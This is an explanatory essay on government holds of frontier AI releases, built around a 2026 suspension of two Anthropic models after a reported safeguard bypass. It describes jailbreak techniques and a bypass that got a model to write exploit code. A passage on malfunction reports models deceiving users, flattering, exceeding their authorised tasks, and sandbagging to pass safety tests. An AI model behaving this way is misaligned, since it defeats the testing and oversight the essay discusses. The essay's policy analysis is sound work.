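# Should governments hold frontier AI releases until a safety defect is fixed? The case for holds and the regulatory-capture objection

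## What it means for a government to hold a model release

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a reported way around Fable's protections. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and access returned 19 days later (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), this was the first government order to use export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it gave practical importance to a question previously discussed mostly in policy papers.

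A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A release hold is a government action that blocks a model's release, or takes it offline after release, until its developer meets a condition, called the lifting condition. A hold on a model already in use is called a suspension.

### How a model reaches its users

A model's learning is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so how far a government can control a release depends on what the developer does with the weights.

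Anthropic keeps its models' weights on servers. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and receive only the answers. The developer can add a filter, bar a customer or shut down the service, and the change takes effect for every user at once.

Other developers publish the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access: models that nobody outside the company can use, models available through apps and APIs, open-weight models that anyone can download, and releases that also include the training data and code. Once the weights are public, no one can recall them. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person can keep a saved copy or find one elsewhere. They can also retrain the model to remove its protections,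 and the developer's later fixes reach only people who choose to install them.

According to a partial rebuttal in Tech Policy Press, most businesses would get an open-weight model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach all of those. It cannot reach offshore users. The argument is sound for ordinary companies, which do not want to run banned software, but it is much weaker for a skilled attacker with a copy on a hard drive, the person officials worry about most. A hold on an open-weight model is therefore most effective before publication. With a server-based model, the government can act before or after launch, provided nobody has stolen the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced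 attackers.

### Safeguards, and ways around them

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some are built into the model, which the developer trains to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as limits on who may have an account, monitoring for patterns of misuse, and safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

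Safeguards can be the main difference between a mass-market product and a restricted one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A hole in Fable's safeguards could therefore be serious, depending on how much of the model's underlying ability it exposed.

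Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes miss harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. As a result, the classifiers also block legitimate programming requests.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Examples from Bengio and colleagues include writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that was rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Many leading models now resist most of these, but people keep finding new ones. Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which unblock one specific behaviour, to universal ones, which unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours.

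Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable before its launch and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic concedes in the same statement that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any developer at present. The company has an interest in saying so, but independent evidence supports the claim. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

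### Five forms of control over release

People use words like "licensing" and "vetting" for arrangements that have little in common. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who decides, who has the burden of proof, and what happens to the model if the decision-maker does nothing.

| Form of control | Who decides | Who bears the burden of proof | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pre-release review | The developer, after government testing | Nobody formally; testers who find a fault must persuade the developer | The model comes out |
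| Approval regime | The regulator | The developer must show that the product is safe | The product stays off the market, unless the law sets a deadline after which it may go on sale |
| One-off hold before launch | An official or agency acting against one model | The government must give a reason to intervene | The model comes out |
| Suspension after launch | An official or agency acting against one model | The government at first; in practice the developer, once the model is off | A model in use stays in use; a suspended one stays off |
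| Company's own delay | The developer | Whoever the company's internal rules say | The model stays unreleased |

The United States already has voluntary review. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, some of models that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. On June 2, Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a more formal version. Officials were to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before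 they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, developers face no penalty for declining to take part and no consequence for a bad result. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

In an approval regime, as *Certified Safe* (2024) defines it, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator explicitly approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The United States uses this method for new drugs and new aircraft designs, and the paper proposes extending it to AI. A company would need permission to train any model above some large threshold of computing power. The regulator and the company would then agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one, and the company could deploy the model only after meeting every requirement.

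Deadlines affect whom a slow review favours in such a regime. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject a new drug, so a slow review favoured the manufacturer. Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Where the law requires explicit approval and sets no effective deadline, an understaffed regulator can keep a product off the market without rejecting it.

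One-off holds let developers launch by default but allow officials to step in against a particular model. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this kind of power in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, writing that government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that third-party assessment finds to present unacceptable risks. In June, Commerce most likely used a cruder tool, an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or activity. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would need, and Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The product doesn't have to be on sale already, so officials could try the same thing before a launch. As Rozenshtein points out, it is uncertain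 whether export law covers people who merely use a model over the internet.

Once a company receives a letter like that, it must keep the model off until the government gives permission, which it did not need the day before. The stakes are also much higher after launch, because customers have come to depend on the product. Anthropic said Fable reached hundreds of millions of people. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company had to work out what would satisfy the government and then do it.

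The European Union's power to suspend works more slowly. A developer does not need permission to launch, but under the AI Act the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* identifies the trigger as noncompliance or serious systemic risk. The EU's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", and if the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and are backed by fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, though the Commission describes talks with providers as its first choice.

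Companies also hold back models voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes. It later limited Mythos 5 to trusted organisations. This is a staged release, in which a developer starts with a few chosen users and may widen access later. A company can end such a delay whenever it likes, and outsiders who think it ended too soon cannot appeal.

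In practice, the boundaries are less clear than the table suggests, especially between voluntary review and a hold before launch. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the early-access period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions, because the thresholds are classified and officials could widen them without public notice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finalised the review framework in August but had not released it. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

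The wording of the executive order supports some of this suspicion. Its disclaimer of licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Commerce used that kind of authority ten days after the president signed the order. A developer who submits a model for voluntary testing now knows that the government can use a compulsory power if it dislikes what it finds.

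### A jailbreak is one kind of defect

Holding a model "until the defect is fixed" assumes that someone can identify the defect and tell when it is gone. This is at least conceivable for a jailbreak, where the safeguards have failed under attack and the danger comes from the attacker. The developer can often repair the safeguards without changing the model itself. Anthropic, for example, responded in June with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Testers can then retry the technique and count how often it works.

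Other defects arise from the model's own behaviour, without an attacker. A model may deceive its user, give harmful medical advice or, when working as an agent, go beyond the task it was authorised to do. A classifier that screens for hacking requests does little to prevent these failures, because the user's request was innocent. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use from malfunction, and they trace part of the malfunction problem to training. Developers reward answers that human raters like, but raters' preferences are an imperfect guide to good behaviour, so models learn, for instance, to flatter.

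The remedies are therefore different and slower. A developer may have to retrain the model, confine it to an environment where it cannot access outside systems, or require a person to approve its actions. Confinement doesn't help when the model's job is to act on outside systems, and human approvers tend to trust the model too much.

It is also harder to prove that a deceptive model has been fixed. Some models may perform below their real ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and a deceptive model could pass the test meant to clear it. Methods for reading a model's internal workings might one day show whether it is deceptive, but Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that these methods were neither common nor known to work as well as other forms of testing. An official who suspends a model over a jailbreak can set a condition for lifting the suspension that testers can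 check within weeks, but it is doubtful that anyone could yet write such a condition for a deceptive model.

### The two objections

The first objection to giving governments this power is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public. Critics expect approval regimes to favour established firms over those trying to enter the market, and they can point to the unpublished US framework. Officials presented it to only a handful of companies, a source told Fortune (2026), and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" would get early access. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

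The other objection is that officials will use the power arbitrarily, to punish a company they dislike or to win concessions from it. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the government's recent AI policy. Anthropic wants a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the June order was none of these, though it does not reject the power itself.

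Addressing one complaint can worsen the other. Written standards and formal procedure are the usual cure for arbitrary power, but large firms with lawyers and testing staff handle them best. How serious either problem is depends largely on facts such as whether developers can fix jailbreaks well enough for an outsider to verify the repair, and whether holding back one model lowers the risk at all when attackers can turn to others of similar ability. The relevant evidence on capture is whether approval rules for products such as drugs and aircraft kept newcomers out, and which companies have gained from the American review so far. On arbitrary power, it is whether governments that have already suspended AI services gave reasons, named a condition for return, and kept to it.

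## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched both models on June 9. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that kept it from answering certain questions, including ones about cybersecurity and biology. Those questions went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 went to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for helping selected organisations find and repair holes in their own software before attackers find them.

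According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the launch date several times and the government had not objected. But parts of the government were already uneasy about who was getting Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace this to the weeks before the launch, when Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive an earlier version. The administration approved the list. Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, though apparently nobody had told Anthropic.

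The order began with a finding at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. Amazon researchers tested Fable that week and found a way to prompt it that bypassed its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

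On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because AI-driven attacks might endanger the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that he also stressed that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him, including those from other labs. Axios found that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

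Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ, though they may all be true. An administration official told Axios that the government had talked to Anthropic for hours early that day and had failed to persuade it to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm Eastern time in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Herrera and Nolan write that Anthropic had the same 90 minutes to either fix the jailbreak or pull the models. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard in that time, so by that afternoon it could comply only by shutting the models down.

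The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that until further notice the company would need an individual licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to the Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he cited export laws covering civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence and explained how to apply for a licence, but gave no basis for restricting these two models. Both models were off by about 10 pm.

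### Why a ban on foreign nationals shut out everyone

In principle, Americans could have kept using Fable, but the deemed-export rule made this difficult. Under that rule, Rozenshtein explains, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The restriction therefore covered a French engineer in Boston as well as a customer in Paris.

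Online services can often detect a user's approximate location but usually not their nationality. Anthropic already blocked access to its products from inside China, but checking nationality would have required it to collect and verify documents from a very large customer base, and the order took effect immediately. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, the company saw no safe way to keep even its American customers connected.

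Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organisations that Anthropic had chosen, but it was suspended too because those organisations employ foreign nationals, as does Anthropic. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control of this kind could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the fault. Whether or not Commerce intended a worldwide shutdown when it drafted the letter, the result matched what officials had demanded by telephone that afternoon.

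### Two accounts of the defect

Commerce gave no reasons publicly, so the fullest statement of the government's side came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. He posted it on X on June 13 and said he drew on conversations with people inside and outside government.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) gives Sacks's account. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had tested Fable and found a way through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. The administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he declined. The government then "reluctantly" imposed the export control and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Sacks considered the flaw grave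 because it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted by Rozenshtein). He thought it inconsistent for a company that called itself safety-first, and had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, to keep a consumer product running with such a flaw. He also denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration.

Sacks was not a neutral witness, since he had publicly accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture the previous October. But others in Washington shared his view of the company's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

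Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the technique had turned up a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that it had read a report it took to be the basis of the order, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It also said the bypass was narrow and gave attackers none of the abilities particular to Mythos. The company called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". According to Axios, its representatives went further in conversations with officials, arguing that the finding did not demonstrate any flaw in Fable's safety systems.

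Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30. It mentioned the exploit code, which its first statement had left out, and accepted that its safeguards were supposed to block the behaviour Amazon had found. It called the case borderline, saying the bypass had entered the classifiers' safety margin but had not reached the dangerous abilities behind it. The omission matters because people familiar with Amazon's concerns said those concerns centred on this type of code, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams call such code a proof of concept and often use it to understand and repair a flaw, so its presence does not show that the model was helping anyone attack.

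Both sides agree that researchers got past a safeguard, and Anthropic has not disputed that Fable was still running when the letter came. Sacks's charge of refusal is right about the outcome. Anthropic complains that the government never said what the threat was. That is a fair criticism of the government, but Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass.

Anthropic judged the severity of the bypass by what it had produced, which was modest, while Sacks judged it by what the guardrails were meant to hold back, a model that by Anthropic's own description can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Someone who reasons as Sacks did will worry about any bypass, even if the first person to use it gets something trivial, because the next person may get more. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on whether the same technique could have unlocked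 more of the model's abilities, and officials offered no public evidence that it could.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such a group might try to copy Mythos by training another model on its answers. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House "didn't raise Chinese access to Mythos" when the two sides discussed the jailbreak.

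Albergotti had one unnamed source for the suspicion about China, but that suspicion would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable. The jailbreak alone does not explain this, because Mythos partners already had permission to do security work with the model and had no need to trick it. If the suspicion influenced officials, repairing Fable's safeguards would have addressed only part of their concern, and by Anthropic's account they had not told the company about the rest.

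### Which other models could do the same

Anthropic gave other models the same tasks to try to show that the bypass had exposed little. On June 30, it reported that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had identified in Amazon's report.

Anthropic said that every model it tested could match Fable on the one exploit demonstration. It listed Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, along with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is the smallest line of Claude models, so if the result is right, a cheap model that anyone could already use was also able to write the exploit.

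Anthropic was a party to the dispute and had a great deal of money at stake, having already filed to list its shares. It also reported only that the models could do these things, not how often they succeeded or how much prompting they needed. Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's account. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that Amazon's testing had found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tried, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Amazon's own. This would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's because Amazon raised the alarm, and it fits Jassy's reported remark to Bessent about all frontier models. However, the newsletter is a second-hand source. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research at Anthropic's request, judged it to be ordinary defensive work.

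Together, this evidence makes it likely that Anthropic was right about the particular vulnerabilities and code, but it is weaker evidence about the bypass itself. Haiku may be near the limit of its ability when it produces an exploit that is far below Fable's limit, so the fact that both models produced it doesn't show how much further a persistent attacker might have pushed Fable. An administration official made a version of this argument to Axios, saying the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

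The two sides also had no agreed standard for settling the dispute. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry lacks a common standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments lack one for deciding when to act. It has begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### Partial permission on June 26

By Sunday, June 14, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington, and they met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails for Fable that nobody could bypass. If that was the demand, no developer could have met it, since every current model can be jailbroken in some way. Two days later Politico reported that a more workable deal was taking shape, in which access would return and the two sides would jointly develop a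 way to judge when a jailbreak is dangerous.

Customers had no part in these talks. One of them, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

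On Friday, June 26, two weeks after the shutdown, Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it. An annex to the letter listed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to these institutions and their foreign-national employees, or to its own foreign-national staff. This removed one of the main practical difficulties of the first order.

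The permission was revocable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". He wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them. He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Axios could not establish exactly how the company had resolved the original concerns.

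Fable 5 remained suspended after Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned. If the defect was a hole in Fable's safeguards, this order makes more sense as a decision about users. Commerce could check a list of named institutions, whereas restoring Fable meant relying on its safeguards to hold against the whole public. Oddly, the letter's wording meant that for the next four days Anthropic's foreign employees could work with Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the more heavily protected version of the same model.

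OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, so by the end of June the federal government was influencing who could use the newest models from two leading developers.

### The terms of return

Lutnick withdrew the export controls on both models on Tuesday, June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on July 1 with its new classifier in place. Lutnick explained on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to its other partners at home and abroad.

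In his letter, Lutnick ties the decision to three commitments by Anthropic. The company agreed to look for security risks on its own initiative and deal with them, to cooperate with officials on standards and protocols for later models as well as these two, and to tell the government about malicious activity (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026; Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

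These terms are much broader than the jailbreak patch Sacks had asked for in June, which Anthropic could finish. The three commitments concern the company's future conduct and are not specific to the Amazon finding. A duty to be proactive or to cooperate has no obvious point at which the company has done enough.

Anthropic published four commitments of its own on the same day, in more detail:

- For models that materially advance what AI can do in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. They can test both before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
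- When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, tell the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also show officials its reports on threats before publishing them and join the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
- It will set up dedicated teams for joint research on government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
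- It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and contribute tests and tools that officials can apply across the field.

Anthropic presented some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing, and it might well have offered much of it without the order. But the legal position had changed. Under the executive order of June 2, a developer can decline pre-release review without penalty, whereas Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future releases was now recorded in a letter whose author could restore the licence requirement. Spencer Fane's lawyers observe that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed, so it is uncertain how far the four that Anthropic published match the three in the letter.

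In the letter's final paragraph, Commerce reserves the right to reconsider and to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic at least controls whether it keeps its commitments. A change in circumstances could mean a new jailbreak, a new suspicion about a customer or a change of mind in Washington, and the letter contains no criteria for which of these would be enough.

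The letter also guarantees no notice before Commerce acts again, no hearing at which Anthropic could contest the facts, and no appeal, according to lawyers at Spencer Fane. Anthropic could therefore face a second order as suddenly as the first, and would again have to negotiate its removal with the officials who issued it. Its customers, who lost a product overnight in June, have no right under the letter to be warned or consulted.

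The terms bind only Anthropic, and Lutnick set no standard for the industry. Another developer whose model has a similar flaw cannot tell from the letter whether Commerce would order a shutdown, or what the developer would have to do to restore access to its model.

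## The case for letting governments hold a release

Commerce never argued in public for the power it used in June, but others had been making the case for years. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency to license AI models above some level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety rules. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) developed the idea in detail. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such rules would bind.

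The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" starts from three problems: a model can have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once it is on sale, and other developers soon reproduce what it can do. The paper argues that self-regulation would probably fall short and compares two stronger remedies. A regulator could penalise developers after they broke a rule, or require a licence before they deployed a model widely and perhaps before they trained one. The paper likens the deployment licence to drug approval but does not call for licensing straight away. It warns that the burden might be excessive for the models of 2023, and it reserves licensing for the riskiest activities, where other methods look inadequate.

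Anderljung and colleagues cite a US poll from January 2022 in which 52% backed a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, and a later survey in which support was 70%. Most respondents had probably not thought much about the question beforehand, so the polls are weak evidence that the idea is good.

Supporters of a power to hold releases rely on five arguments, and some of them support a much narrower power than others.

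### Harm to people outside the sale

When an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who may never have bought anything from the developer. Economists call such a cost to outsiders a negative externality. The developer collects the revenue from an early launch and bears little of the damage, so it has reason to launch sooner than the public would choose. This argument assumes that the model lets attackers do much more than they could with existing tools, and that the victims cannot protect themselves by shopping elsewhere. The second assumption is plainly true of a hospital's patients, but the first has to be shown for each model and was the main point in dispute over Fable.

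The externality argument is weakest where a release also benefits outsiders. As Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge, a model that finds software vulnerabilities could help defenders more than attackers if defenders can find and fix them faster. A government that holds the model back then deprives the hospital's patients of that benefit, and the developer ignores this loss just as it ignores the possible damage. An externality therefore means that the developer's decision leaves out effects on other people, but the developer won't necessarily release too early. Fines or compulsory insurance could also make a developer pay for the harm it causes, so an externality alone doesn't justify a release hold.

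### The cost of waiting alone

Suppose two developers would each like to spend two more months on testing, provided the other does too. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so each has a reason to launch now. A rule that binds both lets them wait without losing customers to each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a competitive race to the bottom "very real". In a passage quoted by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a delay of six weeks "very substantial".

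This argument supports a rule for the whole industry, but not an order against one company, which gives its competitors a chance to get ahead, as the June order did. The argument is also weaker if the main rival is in a country the rule doesn't cover.

Caution may also hurt a company less than the argument assumes. Amodei believes that good practice can spread through competition, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Anthropic's shares also rose about 7% at the opening of trading on the day in November when it announced a delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading, the shares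 had been on the market for only eleven days, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been going round all weekend.

### Developers judging their own models

A developer designs most of the tests on its own model, decides what to publish about them, and earns nothing from the model until it goes on sale. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its Advanced AI Framework, a legislative proposal from June, that "self-assessment is not enough." Fable supports this point, since Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards within days of launch despite all the red-teaming beforehand.

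But this justifies a government power only if someone outside the company can judge the model better, or at least more honestly. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits the economist Friedrich Hayek and concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Anderljung and colleagues add that a regulator without enough expertise comes to depend on the industry for it, which invites capture. Anthropic admits in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. It proposes to build one by giving evaluators access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and leaving them largely free to publish any disagreement. Developers might pick the most lenient evaluator, so agencies could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

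Better evaluators would not fully solve the problem, because sometimes the developer doesn't know what its model can do either. Anderljung and colleagues describe users discovering, after release, that models solved problems much better when told to reason step by step. They also quote Amodei saying that a company has to "deploy it to a million people" before it discovers some of a model's abilities. A hold before launch cannot catch a danger that nobody has seen. This favours a staged release, together with a power to suspend the model if a danger is found later.

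### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments usually let products onto the market and withdraw the bad ones. That works badly if the first failure is a catastrophe or if nobody can withdraw the product. A government that waits for proof of harm from an AI model may be too late to hold its release. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, whose weights Meta offered in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites. The next month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though their copy fell short of the original.

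The argument is much weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, as the June shutdown showed. Users still keep what the model has already given them, and how much that matters depends on the danger. Engineers can repair a software vulnerability once they know about it, but an engineered pathogen keeps spreading. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei suggests that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage. The only actual hold so far concerned cyber risk, the more repairable of the two.

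Fast copying also limits what a hold can achieve. If a rival will reproduce the same ability in six months, a hold gives defenders at most six months, and whether that outweighs its drawbacks depends on how they use the time.

### Liability that comes too late or costs too little

A government could instead let developers release what they like and leave victims to sue. The prospect of paying damages should make developers careful, and no official has to predict harm. Supporters of holds reply that compensation cannot undo deaths, and that a company cannot pay more than it has.

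The second reply is that a company can lose no more than it is worth, so the threat of having to pay damages gives it too little incentive to prevent a larger harm. If a launch by a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $1 billion. It therefore has about a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the harm. In practice it may have even less, because a court would have to trace the damage to that model, and an attacker may have used several models and hidden the evidence.

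However, the leading developers can now afford very large judgments. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Inability to pay still matters for a true catastrophe, and for small developers that a much smaller accident would bankrupt. But Anthropic's proposal would exempt those small developers, because it covers only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The exemption spares newcomers a burden, but it means inability to pay cannot be the main reason for the rule. Anthropic also does not propose to replace liability, since under its framework a developer that complied with federal rules could still face claims under state law.

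### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

Amodei published his essay on June 10, the day after Fable's launch and two days before the order to shut it down. The essay marked a change of position. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take, and feared that early legislation would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. It therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, including state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

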